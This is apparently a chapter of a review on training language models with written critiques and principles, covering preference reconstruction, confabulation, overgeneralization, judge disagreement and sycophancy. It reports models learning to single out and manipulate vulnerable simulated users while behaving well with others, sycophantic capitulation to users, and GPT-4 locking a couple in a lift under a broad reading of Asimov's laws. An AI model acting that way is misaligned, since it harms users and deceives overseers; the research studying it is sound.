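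A written reason can also show that the obvious explanation for a choice is wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One asked the user to rephrase the concern in English. The annotator preferred the other, which was longer and asked what "flurk" and "glooben" meant, and wrote that the first answer seemed a little snarky and dismissive. Anyone who saw only the choice might conclude instead that the annotator likes detail.

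The main reply to worries about compression is that a pretrained model already has a lot of information about people. Suppose training on human writing has led it to rule out a weight of 1 for kindness. That leaves twelve possible pairs of weights before the woman speaks, and three of them fit her statement that honesty matters more. Her sentence carries 2 bits instead of 1.4, and leaves 1.6 unknown instead of 2.6. A short critique can therefore teach a pretrained model more than it would teach a model without that information. But if this woman is the rare person who hardly cares about kindness, the model has already ruled out her real values, and her sentence won't correct that mistake.

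### Squeezing choices into a list of principles

Researchers have measured how much of people's judgment survives in a short list of principles. Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to produce judgments. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way and look for principles that would explain judgments people have already made:

1. A model reads two answers and a person's choice between them, and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
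2. The researchers group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. A model applies each remaining principle to all the pairs, and the researchers count how often it picks the answer that the person chose.
4. They keep the most successful few, typically five.

A model with this list in its prompt then predicts people's choices. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives results for GPT-4o.

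| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, a general set of requests | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same choices reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| People from one region who favoured a particular model | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| People from another region who disliked a particular model | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The second row is good evidence that principles carry information. GPT-4o's default preferences would lead it to the wrong answer on most of the reversed choices, and five sentences were enough to change that. The regional results are weaker evidence because Findeis and colleagues tested those principles on the same choices they had derived them from. Still, each group's principles fit that group's choices better than the other group's principles did. One group's lists favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail.

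In the first row, the predictions were 4 points worse with the principles. This may be chance, since each test had only 65 pairs, but Findeis and colleagues plausibly suggest that GPT-4o may have focused on the list even where its own understanding of what people like was more nuanced. If so, a written principle can keep a model from using some of the background knowledge that would otherwise have filled the principle's gaps.

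*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, three collections of choices and lists of 30 principles. The principles reproduced 64.5 per cent of choices that had not been used to write them. Discarding weak principles early and rewriting doubtful ones raised this to 65.5 per cent. If the errors are evenly spread, a prediction that is right 65 per cent of the time provides only about 0.07 bits of information about a choice that carries one bit.

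Part of the shortfall probably comes from inconsistency in people's judgments, not from the principles. People disagree with one another, as Scheurer's annotators often did about summaries, and sometimes with themselves. No list of principles can predict the random part of that variation.

But the lists also leave out how to combine the principles. Clifford and colleagues compared the decisions of a model that read the whole list with the results of a simple majority vote among the principles. The two agreed 73 per cent of the time with the original principles and 78 per cent with the improved ones. A list that contains "be honest" and "be kind" doesn't settle what to write to a brother who needs money. The model applying the list has to decide, so some of the success that seems to come from the principles really comes from the model's own judgment.

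Principles that reproduce a person's choices may not be her reasons for making them. Findeis and colleagues stress that quite different lists of principles can fit the same choices equally well. In two large collections of choices, the principle of picking the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly every choice and matched about 57 per cent of those it applied to. Hardly anyone would describe their own standard that way. The annotators may have wanted thorough answers, which tend to be long, or length may have swayed them without their noticing.

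Bell and colleagues tried to get closer to annotators' real reasons by deriving principles from the explanations they wrote alongside their choices. When 51 people compared the resulting constitution with one derived from choices alone, 41 preferred it for their own use. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the explanations, because half of the ten principles in the preferred constitution came from a separate survey about how AI should behave. People who saw the principles one at a time also showed little preference for either set.

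### Reasons that people give but did not have

Asking annotators why they chose the longer answer helps only if they know. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. *Stranger than Fiction* describes such answers as confabulation, in which a person who doesn't know why she did something offers a reason anyway, without intending to deceive.

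*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that their participants may have been responding to what the experiment seemed to demand of them. According to *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, later experiments on the position effect have found that people sometimes favour items at the edge of a display and sometimes avoid them. Even so, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later review, treats as established the broader finding that when people report the causes of their behaviour, they often report a plausible theory about those causes.

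*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson doubted that people know why they feel something, but not that they know what they feel, so this is less damaging to critiques than it first appears. The critic of the message to the brother can know that she disapproves of it, and she can point to the invented repair bill, which anyone can check. She is less reliable when she explains that she disapproves because her parents taught her to value candour. Developers who want reliable critiques should probably ask critics what is wrong with an answer, and where, before asking why they disapprove of it.

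Asking people to approve a description of their values is not a reliable way to check its accuracy. In the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues, people who had affirmed or removed the model's statements clearly preferred the profile of their tastes that included these corrections, even though the corrections had not improved predictions of their choices at all. A critic might likewise find a rubric drawn from her own critiques flattering and approve it.

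The problem is sharper for moral judgments. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) told 30 students a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students condemned the couple, and an interviewer used the facts of the story to rebut each reason the students gave. Many admitted that they couldn't explain their judgment but kept it. If moral judgment usually works like this, a model trained on critiques is learning justifications that people made up afterwards.

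Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) disputed this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. They found that many participants didn't believe the couple would come to no harm, and that others thought incest was wrong whether or not it harmed anyone. After they took these reasons into account, only one of 53 participants still counted as dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or Rationalizations*, objected that agreeing with a reason when a researcher offers it doesn't show that a person's judgment rests on it. When they accepted a reason only from participants who also stated it themselves or applied it consistently to other cases, dumbfounding reappeared.

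The dispute remains open, but the participants in the reply by Royzman and colleagues had reasons that the original interviewer had ruled out. A critic who thinks lying is wrong even when it harms nobody would face the same problem with a feedback form whose only question is "Who could this answer harm?", because she would have to invent a harm or leave the box empty.

### Explanations that change the judgment

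Having to explain a judgment may also change it. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with professional tasters' rankings, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Wilson and Schooler suggest that the students who gave reasons focused on features that were easy to describe and adjusted their ratings to match.

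A follow-up by Wilson and colleagues (1993) measured students' satisfaction with their own choices rather than their agreement with professional tasters, whose preferences students need not share. Students picked a poster to take home, and those who had first explained their preferences were less happy with their choice about three weeks later. Neither jam nor posters involve moral values, so it is unclear whether writing critiques has a similar effect. But a critic who must write a paragraph about every message might come to care more about faults she can name, such as a false excuse, than about a faintly condescending tone that she notices but can't describe. Developers could test for this by having some critics rate the answers before writing about them and others afterwards.

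People will even explain moral views they don't hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate on a paper survey how strongly they agreed with a set of moral statements. A hidden patch of glue then replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so that someone who had agreed that a practice should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original position at least once. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* reports that such swaps can also cause lasting changes in people's attitudes.

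The language people use also matters. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa and colleagues (2014) asked 725 people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to his death to stop a tram from killing five others. Eighteen per cent of those who read the question in their native language said yes, compared with 44 per cent of those who read it in a foreign language. When asked instead whether they would flip a switch to divert the tram towards one person, about 80 per cent said yes in either language. A meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021), *The Foreign Language Effect on Decision-Making*, found the same general tendency across many experiments.

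The foreign-language answers are not necessarily distorted, because a second language may dull an emotional reaction that people would endorse or one they would rather not have. Either way, a company that collects critiques in English from people who grew up speaking other languages may train its model on somewhat different values from those they would express in their first language.

### The case against values as bare text

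*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects to writing values as plain text, at least without an account of what a value is. Its targets include constitutions and other written specifications for models, and much of the objection also applies to written critiques.

One objection is that a bare statement of a value gives a model no reliable way to reason about a new case. Suppose a model has been told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without the answers. "Be helpful" doesn't settle which is right, because it leaves out how helpfulness relates to learning or integrity. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may create unpredictable conflicts. This loss of detail is serious, though hardly unique to AI. McKinlay, De Vos and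 colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and found that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, which leaves developers to interpret them.

Another objection is that putting values into words can distort them. When asked about their values, people often answer with slogans, such as "Family Values" or "Abolish the Police", which may express a considered position or just loyalty to a group. The text of a conversation also doesn't show which views a person already held and which she accepted from the model. The glued survey makes this worry more credible, because people defended moral positions that a researcher had slipped into their answers. They may well do the same for positions that a chatbot drafted for them.

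Edelman and colleagues do not want to return to comparisons, which they consider worse in some ways. A choice to put career before family looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. They instead propose "thick models of value," which restrict the form a value can take without dictating which values people should hold. For example, a system might accept something as a value only if the person cares about it for more than its usefulness, or only if she can justify it to the other people it affects.

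Klingefjord and colleagues developed a method called moral graph elicitation. They used a model to interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and to have them reflect on what they would pay attention to in making such a choice. Some began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible", but on reflection paid attention to whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of the collected values to another in a particular situation, and the researchers used these judgments to link the values into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

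The graph preserves some of what a flat list leaves out by recording which value people think should give way in which circumstances. But agreement that a process was fair doesn't show that it captured anyone's values accurately. A model must still interpret the text of each value, and the model that conducted the interviews may have shaped the answers through its suggestions. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

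The interviews do suggest that putting a value into words can improve it. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone torn between honesty and tact who finds a broader value, such as respect for the person she is talking to, that explains when each should come first. The critic of the message to the brother might find such a value by writing critiques. She might start with "it gets there by a lie" and, after a few more messages, realize that she minds the excuse because it treats her brother as someone who can't handle a refusal. Her later critiques would then differ from her earlier ones, and a developer who averaged them all would obscure the improvement. It is hard to tell this kind of growth from the drift that Wilson and Schooler found. A reasonable test is whether she still endorses the new value later, on cases she has not yet discussed.

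### Values that resist being written down

Some values may be impossible to state as principles. Heylighen (2026) argues this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starting with ordinary decisions. Someone buying a product might care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and the list grows as she thinks. Even if she stopped at 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how elegant the product is or how much safety she would trade for elegance, and the criteria may interact in ways that no set of weights can express. Heylighen adds that most values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it and so can't state them fully.

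Heylighen doesn't rule out that models can learn such values. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and they absorb many of the values that people showed in it without stating them. This reduces the problem, but it helps most with widely shared values. The problem remains for values peculiar to one person, which are the ones critiques are supposed to supply.

A critic doesn't have to define a value to apply it. Many people who couldn't define tact can spot a tactless message, and their reactions to particular cases gradually narrow down what they value. The woman who said that honesty matters more to her than kindness left six possible pairs of weights. She now reads a message that is slightly more honest than the alternative but less kind by twice as much, and she says it is too cruel to be worth it. Her weight on honesty must then be less than twice her weight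 on kindness, which leaves only (3,2) and (4,3). The model now has 3 of the 4 bits, and she has never had to state a weight. A general statement like "I believe in honesty and kindness" would have ruled out hardly any pairs.

Critiques of particular cases can also miss values, because critics comment on what models do wrong and may never mention a value the model already respects. Bell and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another with what people in a different study wrote about how AI should behave in general, searching both for words related to several themes.

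| Theme | Reasons for particular choices | General statements about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

The two groups answered different questions about different things, so the exact gaps don't mean much. But the low figures for safety and fairness in the first column are to be expected if most of the answers were already safe and fair. A developer who concluded from these comments that people hardly care about fairness would be making the same mistake as a grader that treats every unmentioned feature as unimportant. Collecting some general statements alongside the critiques takes little effort and helps guard against this mistake.

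De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers another way to fill the gaps. He points out that people value far more than they ever get a chance to show. He is confident, for instance, that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although the two have never met. He can infer this because people value many things for the sake of other things, in this case health. In his account, the value of an outcome $o$ is

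$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. Suppose the woman values her brother's trust at 10 and its loss at 0, and believes that telling the truth raises the chance of keeping it from 60 to 90 per cent. Honesty is then worth 3 to her through trust, plus whatever it is worth in itself.

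The formula also shows that "it gets there by a lie" leaves out why the critic objects to lies. If she objects only because they endanger trust, she should have no complaint about a lie that the brother could never discover, but if she values honesty for its own sake, she should object to it just as much. A model can't tell from her critique which reason she has, and a plain ranking of messages by how much she values them wouldn't show it either. One more critique from her, of an undetectable lie, could show which it is.

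Knowing her reasons would also raise the question, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open, of whether an AI should help a person smoke if he values smoking only because he falsely believes it is harmless. The woman might also approve of the repair bill only because she wrongly believes that a plain refusal would crush her brother. If a model had this information, it would be unclear whether it should write the message she asked for or the one she would want if she knew her brother better.

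## How models misapply the critiques and principles they are given

Training can go wrong even when a critic means what she writes and words it well. The model may apply her critique where it doesn't belong, interpret it differently from how she meant it, defer to a mistaken critique, or blend hers with critiques from people who want something else.

### Critiques applied too widely

A model trained on the critique "Kind, but it gets there by a lie" might become blunt with everyone, or refuse to write a story in which a character lies. The critic was judging one message, but as Tayal and colleagues point out, feedback that changes a model's parameters affects all its later conversations.

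Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, call this overgeneralization. They collected 100 pieces of feedback that apply only in some situations, such as a request that answers to Python coding questions contain nothing but code. Their method, C3PO, turns one such sentence into training data:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies.
2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which resemble those requests but fall outside the feedback. Asking whether Python or Julia is more popular, for instance, calls for a sentence and not for code.
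3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
4. The model answers every request, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback.
5. Training favours the revised answers in the first group and the original answers everywhere else.

The quantity to minimize has a term for each group of requests:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(\text{near misses})$$

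DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a revised answer $y^+$, an original answer $y^-$ and the original model $\pi_0$, its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

This falls as the policy learns to favour the revision over the original. The two SFT terms apply ordinary fine-tuning on the original model's answers to preserve its behaviour.

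Stephan and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The left-hand column shows how much better the trained model followed the feedback than the original model did, in cases where the feedback applied. The right-hand column shows how much the model's behaviour changed in cases where it should have stayed the same. GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and the maximum in both columns is 1.

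| Method | Follows feedback where it applies | Changes where it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, plus original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on revised answers alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Models trained with C3PO follow the feedback somewhat less than models given it in the prompt, but C3PO cuts unwanted changes by 70 per cent. The results for DPO alone suggest that most of this reduction comes from the examples of where not to apply the feedback. Without those examples, the model's responses to irrelevant requests changed as much as they did with the feedback in its prompt.

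The feedback in this experiment was easier to apply in the right places than most critiques of values, since much of it concerned style and the situations it covered were fairly clear. For the remark about the lie, GPT-4 would have to decide whether a villain's false alibi, a surprise party and a parent's story about Father Christmas count as more lies or as near misses, where the critique shouldn't apply. C3PO would then train the model to follow GPT-4's boundary, which may differ from the critic's. As a precaution, the critic could sort a few dozen of the generated requests herself, which would take little time.

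Models make similar mistakes with facts stored in memory rather than learned in training. In an example from *PersistBench* (2026), a user with a fear of deep water asked about deep-sea documentaries, and the model talked about the phobia instead of recommending any. The word "deep" had linked the two. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models gave more attention to stored memories than to the user's request, and that systems often retrieved irrelevant memories. A model trained on critiques of lies could well make the same kind of error whenever a request contains the word "lie".

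*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) proposes preventing an unwanted trait by asking for it during training. Suppose the honest messages in the training data also happen to be curt. Developers add an instruction to be curt to the training prompts, so the model can learn curtness as a response to that instruction, and they drop the instruction when the model is in use. The method reduced unwanted side effects of fine-tuning, but developers can only ask for side effects they foresee.

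### Sorting feedback by how far it should reach

Real comments often mix a correction with a personal wish. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have the model split each comment into parts and sort them. Let $V(x)$ be all the answers that fully do what the user asked, and $V(x; c)$ those that also satisfy part $c$ of the comment. If

$$V(x; c) = V(x)$$

then every valid answer must satisfy $c$, and the model treats it as a general fix. If $V(x; c)$ is smaller but not empty, $c$ is an optional refinement. A factual correction is a fix, for example, while a wish for an analogy from the kitchen is a refinement. The method discards parts that are unclear, contradictory or about something else.

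General fixes change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from its previous behaviour. Refinements train a separate add-on that reads the request and a draft answer, then either leaves the draft alone or recommends a change.

When Qwen3-8B sorted comments from real conversations, it classed only 19 per cent of the parts as general fixes, 43 per cent as refinements and 38 per cent as unusable. Training whole comments into a model's defaults therefore includes much that was never meant to apply generally. On a test with simulated users, sorting the comments raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole comments raised it to only 49.6. Gains from real users' comments were smaller.

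Training examples in which the add-on should leave a draft alone helped here too. When Li and colleagues removed them, another model, Ministral, scored 57.6 per cent on IFEval's explicit instructions, down from 69.7 per cent.

Honesty is hard to classify under this scheme. A message with an invented repair bill does everything the woman asked for, so a model could reasonably treat the critique "it gets there by a lie" as an optional refinement. The critique counts as a general fix only if the model already believes that a valid answer has to be honest, which is what the critic was trying to teach it.

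### One principle, several verdicts

Suppose developers turn the critic's remark into the principle "Do not deceive", and the model writes "It's not a good month for this." The month really is bad, but that isn't why the woman is refusing. One judge may pass the message because it contains no false statement, and another may fail it because it misleads.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar disagreement. A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, because nothing in it was false. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke the rules, because deliberately leaving out well-established science made it inaccurate.

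To find such cases, the researchers had models write more than 410,000 requests that set one value against another. Twelve models answered them, and Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers used the standard deviation of these scores to measure how much the models disagreed. Most of the models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

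Zhang and colleagues then had three models judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec. The judges faulted all five answers in 9.7 per cent of cases where the answers differed most, compared with 0.7 per cent where they were alike. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. Some of these cases involved a direct conflict between principles, such as assuming that a user means well and withholding information that could do harm.

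Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. The requests were designed to be difficult, so judges would presumably agree more often on everyday ones. But Constitutional AI relies on a model for this kind of judgment, so on hard cases the policy's training would depend heavily on which model the developers chose.

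Models also often disagree about how rules apply to ordinary conversations. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), five open models judged 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was more than 85 per cent for a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

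Some of this is probably confusion about when a rule applies. A bread recipe doesn't indicate any desire about humanity, and judges could easily disagree about whether it breaks the rule or the rule is irrelevant to it. He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies.

### Borrowing rules of interpretation from the law

Courts have long experience of vague rules, and He and colleagues adapted two of their remedies. They measured disagreement by entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who reach verdict $y$, the entropy is

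$$-\sum_y P(y) \log_2 P(y)$$

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous. With five judges, it is 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

One remedy is to tell every judge how to interpret the principles. The researchers wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading broadly for its purpose. Without these instructions, all five models tended to read principles broadly, though most read the rule against offending non-western traditions narrowly. Broad readings can go badly wrong. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple who seemed unaware of a lockdown for a deadly virus asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in.

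Giving all the judges the same instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. Which instructions worked depended on the rule, so no one way of reading the rules was best for all five.

The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A model proposed revisions, and the researchers kept those on which 12 copies of one judge, each given different instructions, agreed most. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became a rule to prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm, which lowered its entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. Entropy also fell, from 0.265 to 0.027, when a rule that answers must "discourage and oppose" torture was changed to say that they must not "promote or condone" it.

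The second revision produces agreement partly because it requires less of an answer. A bread recipe now clearly passes, but an answer that stays silent when a user praises torture might pass too. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what a rule's author intended. Rewording the critic's principle as "Contains no false statement" would make it clear, but "It's not a good month for this" would always pass.

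Courts also consult earlier rulings and records of why lawmakers passed a law. Critiques could similarly show how a criterion was applied before and why it exists. Developers who distil critiques into a rubric could keep the originals attached to each criterion. A judge using the rubric who is unsure how to grade an evasive message could then look up what the critic said about an earlier one.

### Giving in to mistaken criticism

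Training on critiques teaches a model to change its answer when someone objects, and in many experiments the objections are always sound. Klissarov and colleagues, for example, used a teacher that could see the solution and commented only when the student was wrong. Such a student never has to reject a criticism, so its safest policy is to accept them all.

Users' objections are less reliable. Suppose a model gets 90 answers in 100 right, and users object to 8 of the 10 wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. If the model always gives in, it will correct at most 8 errors and abandon 9 correct answers, leaving it with at most 89 right answers, slightly fewer than if it had ignored every objection.

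Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with its user whatever the merits. Studies from 2023 measured it in two ways. Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues told models a user's views and measured how far the answers moved towards those views. Sharma and colleagues and Laban and colleagues let models answer first, then challenged the answers and counted how often the models retracted them. They found sycophancy in most of the assistants they tested. Sharma and colleagues also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them over a correct one, so training on people's choices can reward agreement.

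Models still tend to favor the user's view. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading chat models of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and newer models were neither better nor worse than older ones. Some of those leanings may have been right, so favoring them was not necessarily an error.

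In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how user pushback affects models' moral judgments. They had eleven recent models judge whether the actions in 240 short moral stories were wrong. They then replayed each conversation with and without a line of pushback and compared how often the model changed its verdict, since models sometimes do so without any pressure.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
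|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |

How easily a model is swayed by an opinion is almost unrelated to how easily it is swayed by a challenge, with an average correlation of −0.01 between the two rankings. A single sycophancy score doesn't capture this difference, or how much depends on the model's own uncertainty. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 was closest to undecided, a contrary opinion raised its rate of changing sides by 92 points, while Claude Opus 5 did not move at all. Critics are most likely to disagree about difficult moral cases, which may also be where a model gives way most easily.

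The stories come with consensus verdicts, but Huang and Zhang did not treat those as the truth, so these results don't show whether a change of verdict was a mistake. On arithmetic problems, which have right answers, they found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. Developers want the first behaviour but could easily train the second, because a model that changes a wrong answer earns the same reward whether it reworked the problem or just gave in. Mixing false critiques into the training, and rewarding the model for keeping a correct answer, would at least give checking an advantage over giving in.

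*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to giving in after a correct factual answer. Removing the pattern from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reduced how often it switched to a different answer by 4.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 27 per cent. The model was still about as likely to abandon its answer without switching to another.

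### Learning to win approval

A model that trains on users' reactions can also learn to influence them. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on real users' replies from old conversations with other models, so the model they trained could not affect those replies. A model that learns from replies to its own answers can do better either by improving the answers or by finding ones that users are less likely to complain about.

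*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained on approval from simulated users, only some of whom were open to manipulation. Even when only 2 per cent of users were, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. The manipulation would barely affect an average over all users. Further safety training and filtering by a judge model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

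Users can reward bad answers even when the model isn't manipulating them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations between people and chatbots. Twelve conversations contained factual claims, and nine of those twelve had at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics noticed the model inventing things, but few people know that much about every topic they discuss with a chatbot.

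### Critics who want different things

The same study examined what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, at 49 per cent, and no other value reached 25 per cent. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought experts suppress. A critique that an answer "isn't truthful" could therefore call for opposite corrections, depending on who wrote it.

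Other wishes conflicted openly. Of those who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57 per cent were in favour, 33 per cent were against and the rest had mixed feelings. Suppose a grader places each answer on a scale from 0 (mechanical) to 1 (human), and each camp's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its end of the scale. The grader that minimizes total dissatisfaction will aim for

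$$\frac{57}{57 + 33} \approx 0.63$$

The result is a model with a somewhat human manner, which neither camp requested.

Combining critiques feature by feature can turn out worse than a compromise. Suppose three critics comment on the message to the brother:

| | Gives the real reason | Apologizes | Offers help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | Yes | Yes | No, it's patronizing |
| Second critic | Yes | No, she did nothing wrong | Yes |
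| Third critic | No, it's private | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A grader that adds up the votes will give its highest score to a message with all three features, even though every critic objects to that message and would have been content if it had left out one feature.

If developers pool critiques without adjusting for who wrote them, someone who writes 50 counts 50 times as much as someone who writes one, and people who put up with bad answers in silence don't count at all. Filtering for quality also skews whose critiques are used. Li and colleagues had a model check whether comments were relevant, specific, and clear about what was wrong and what to do. Only about half of the real tasks came with a comment that met every criterion. Keeping only those comments would favour people who find it easy to explain themselves in writing, and probably people writing in their first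 language.

Critics' gender and education affect what they ask for. In the study by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, men were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for a friendly or caring AI. People with graduate or professional degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11 points less likely to ask for politeness. These comparisons were exploratory, and everyone in the sample was an English-speaking online worker. If the differences hold up, a panel of highly educated men would tend to produce a curter model than the public would choose.

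Drawing principles from a wider group of people makes them more representative but doesn't stop them from conflicting. He et al. describe a project in which Anthropic invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a constitution. One proposal was that AI should accept people of every race and religion, and another was that developers should not train it on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organizers kept only the proposals with enough agreement, but He et al. still found conflicts among them.

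Written critiques can preserve the reasons and conditions behind people's preferences, as long as developers don't average them too early. Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking can record only that one group puts free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, whereas people who give reasons can debate their disagreement and sometimes resolve it. Many respondents in the survey qualified their wishes with phrases such as "unless explicitly requested". The third critic might accept a message that gives the reason if the woman has said she doesn't mind sharing it, and a grader could learn that condition from a written critique but not from a vote.

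Where people still disagree, developers could train different behaviour for different users. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale favour some personalization and cite a proposal to allow it within limits set by the community. A woman who is happy to give her brother a made-up repair bill as an excuse would then get that excuse from the model unless the limits forbid it. Her brother has the most reason to object to the lie, but he isn't a user, so developers would never ask him for a critique.

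## Testing whether a model learned the value or only the wording

Suppose developers train a model on the remark "Kind, but it gets there by a lie", and the model then writes an honest refusal for the woman to send her brother. It may have learned to be honest, or only to avoid mentioning repair bills, or to be frank with relatives about money. All three lessons would produce the same message here, so developers need to test the model on requests where each lesson would produce a different response.

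### Four tests

Developers should write the test cases before training, so that nobody can choose them to flatter the result. They can then run four tests, leaving the one that takes most of the critics' time until last:

1. Give the policy new requests that call for the same value but share no people, topic or wording with the training messages.
2. Give it requests where the value should yield or doesn't apply.
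3. Repeat the requests in other wordings and other languages.
4. Show the answers to the original critics and ask whether they endorse them.

For the first test, the woman might ask for a job reference for a friend who was often late, or a progress report on a stalled project. In both, a lie would be the easiest way to be kind. Using several kinds of request would make the test more useful. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception. The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five tests for each kind of misbehaviour, and a separate program then applied a test the agents had never seen. Models trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the unseen test for all ten kinds, but methods tuned on a single test did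 not generalize.

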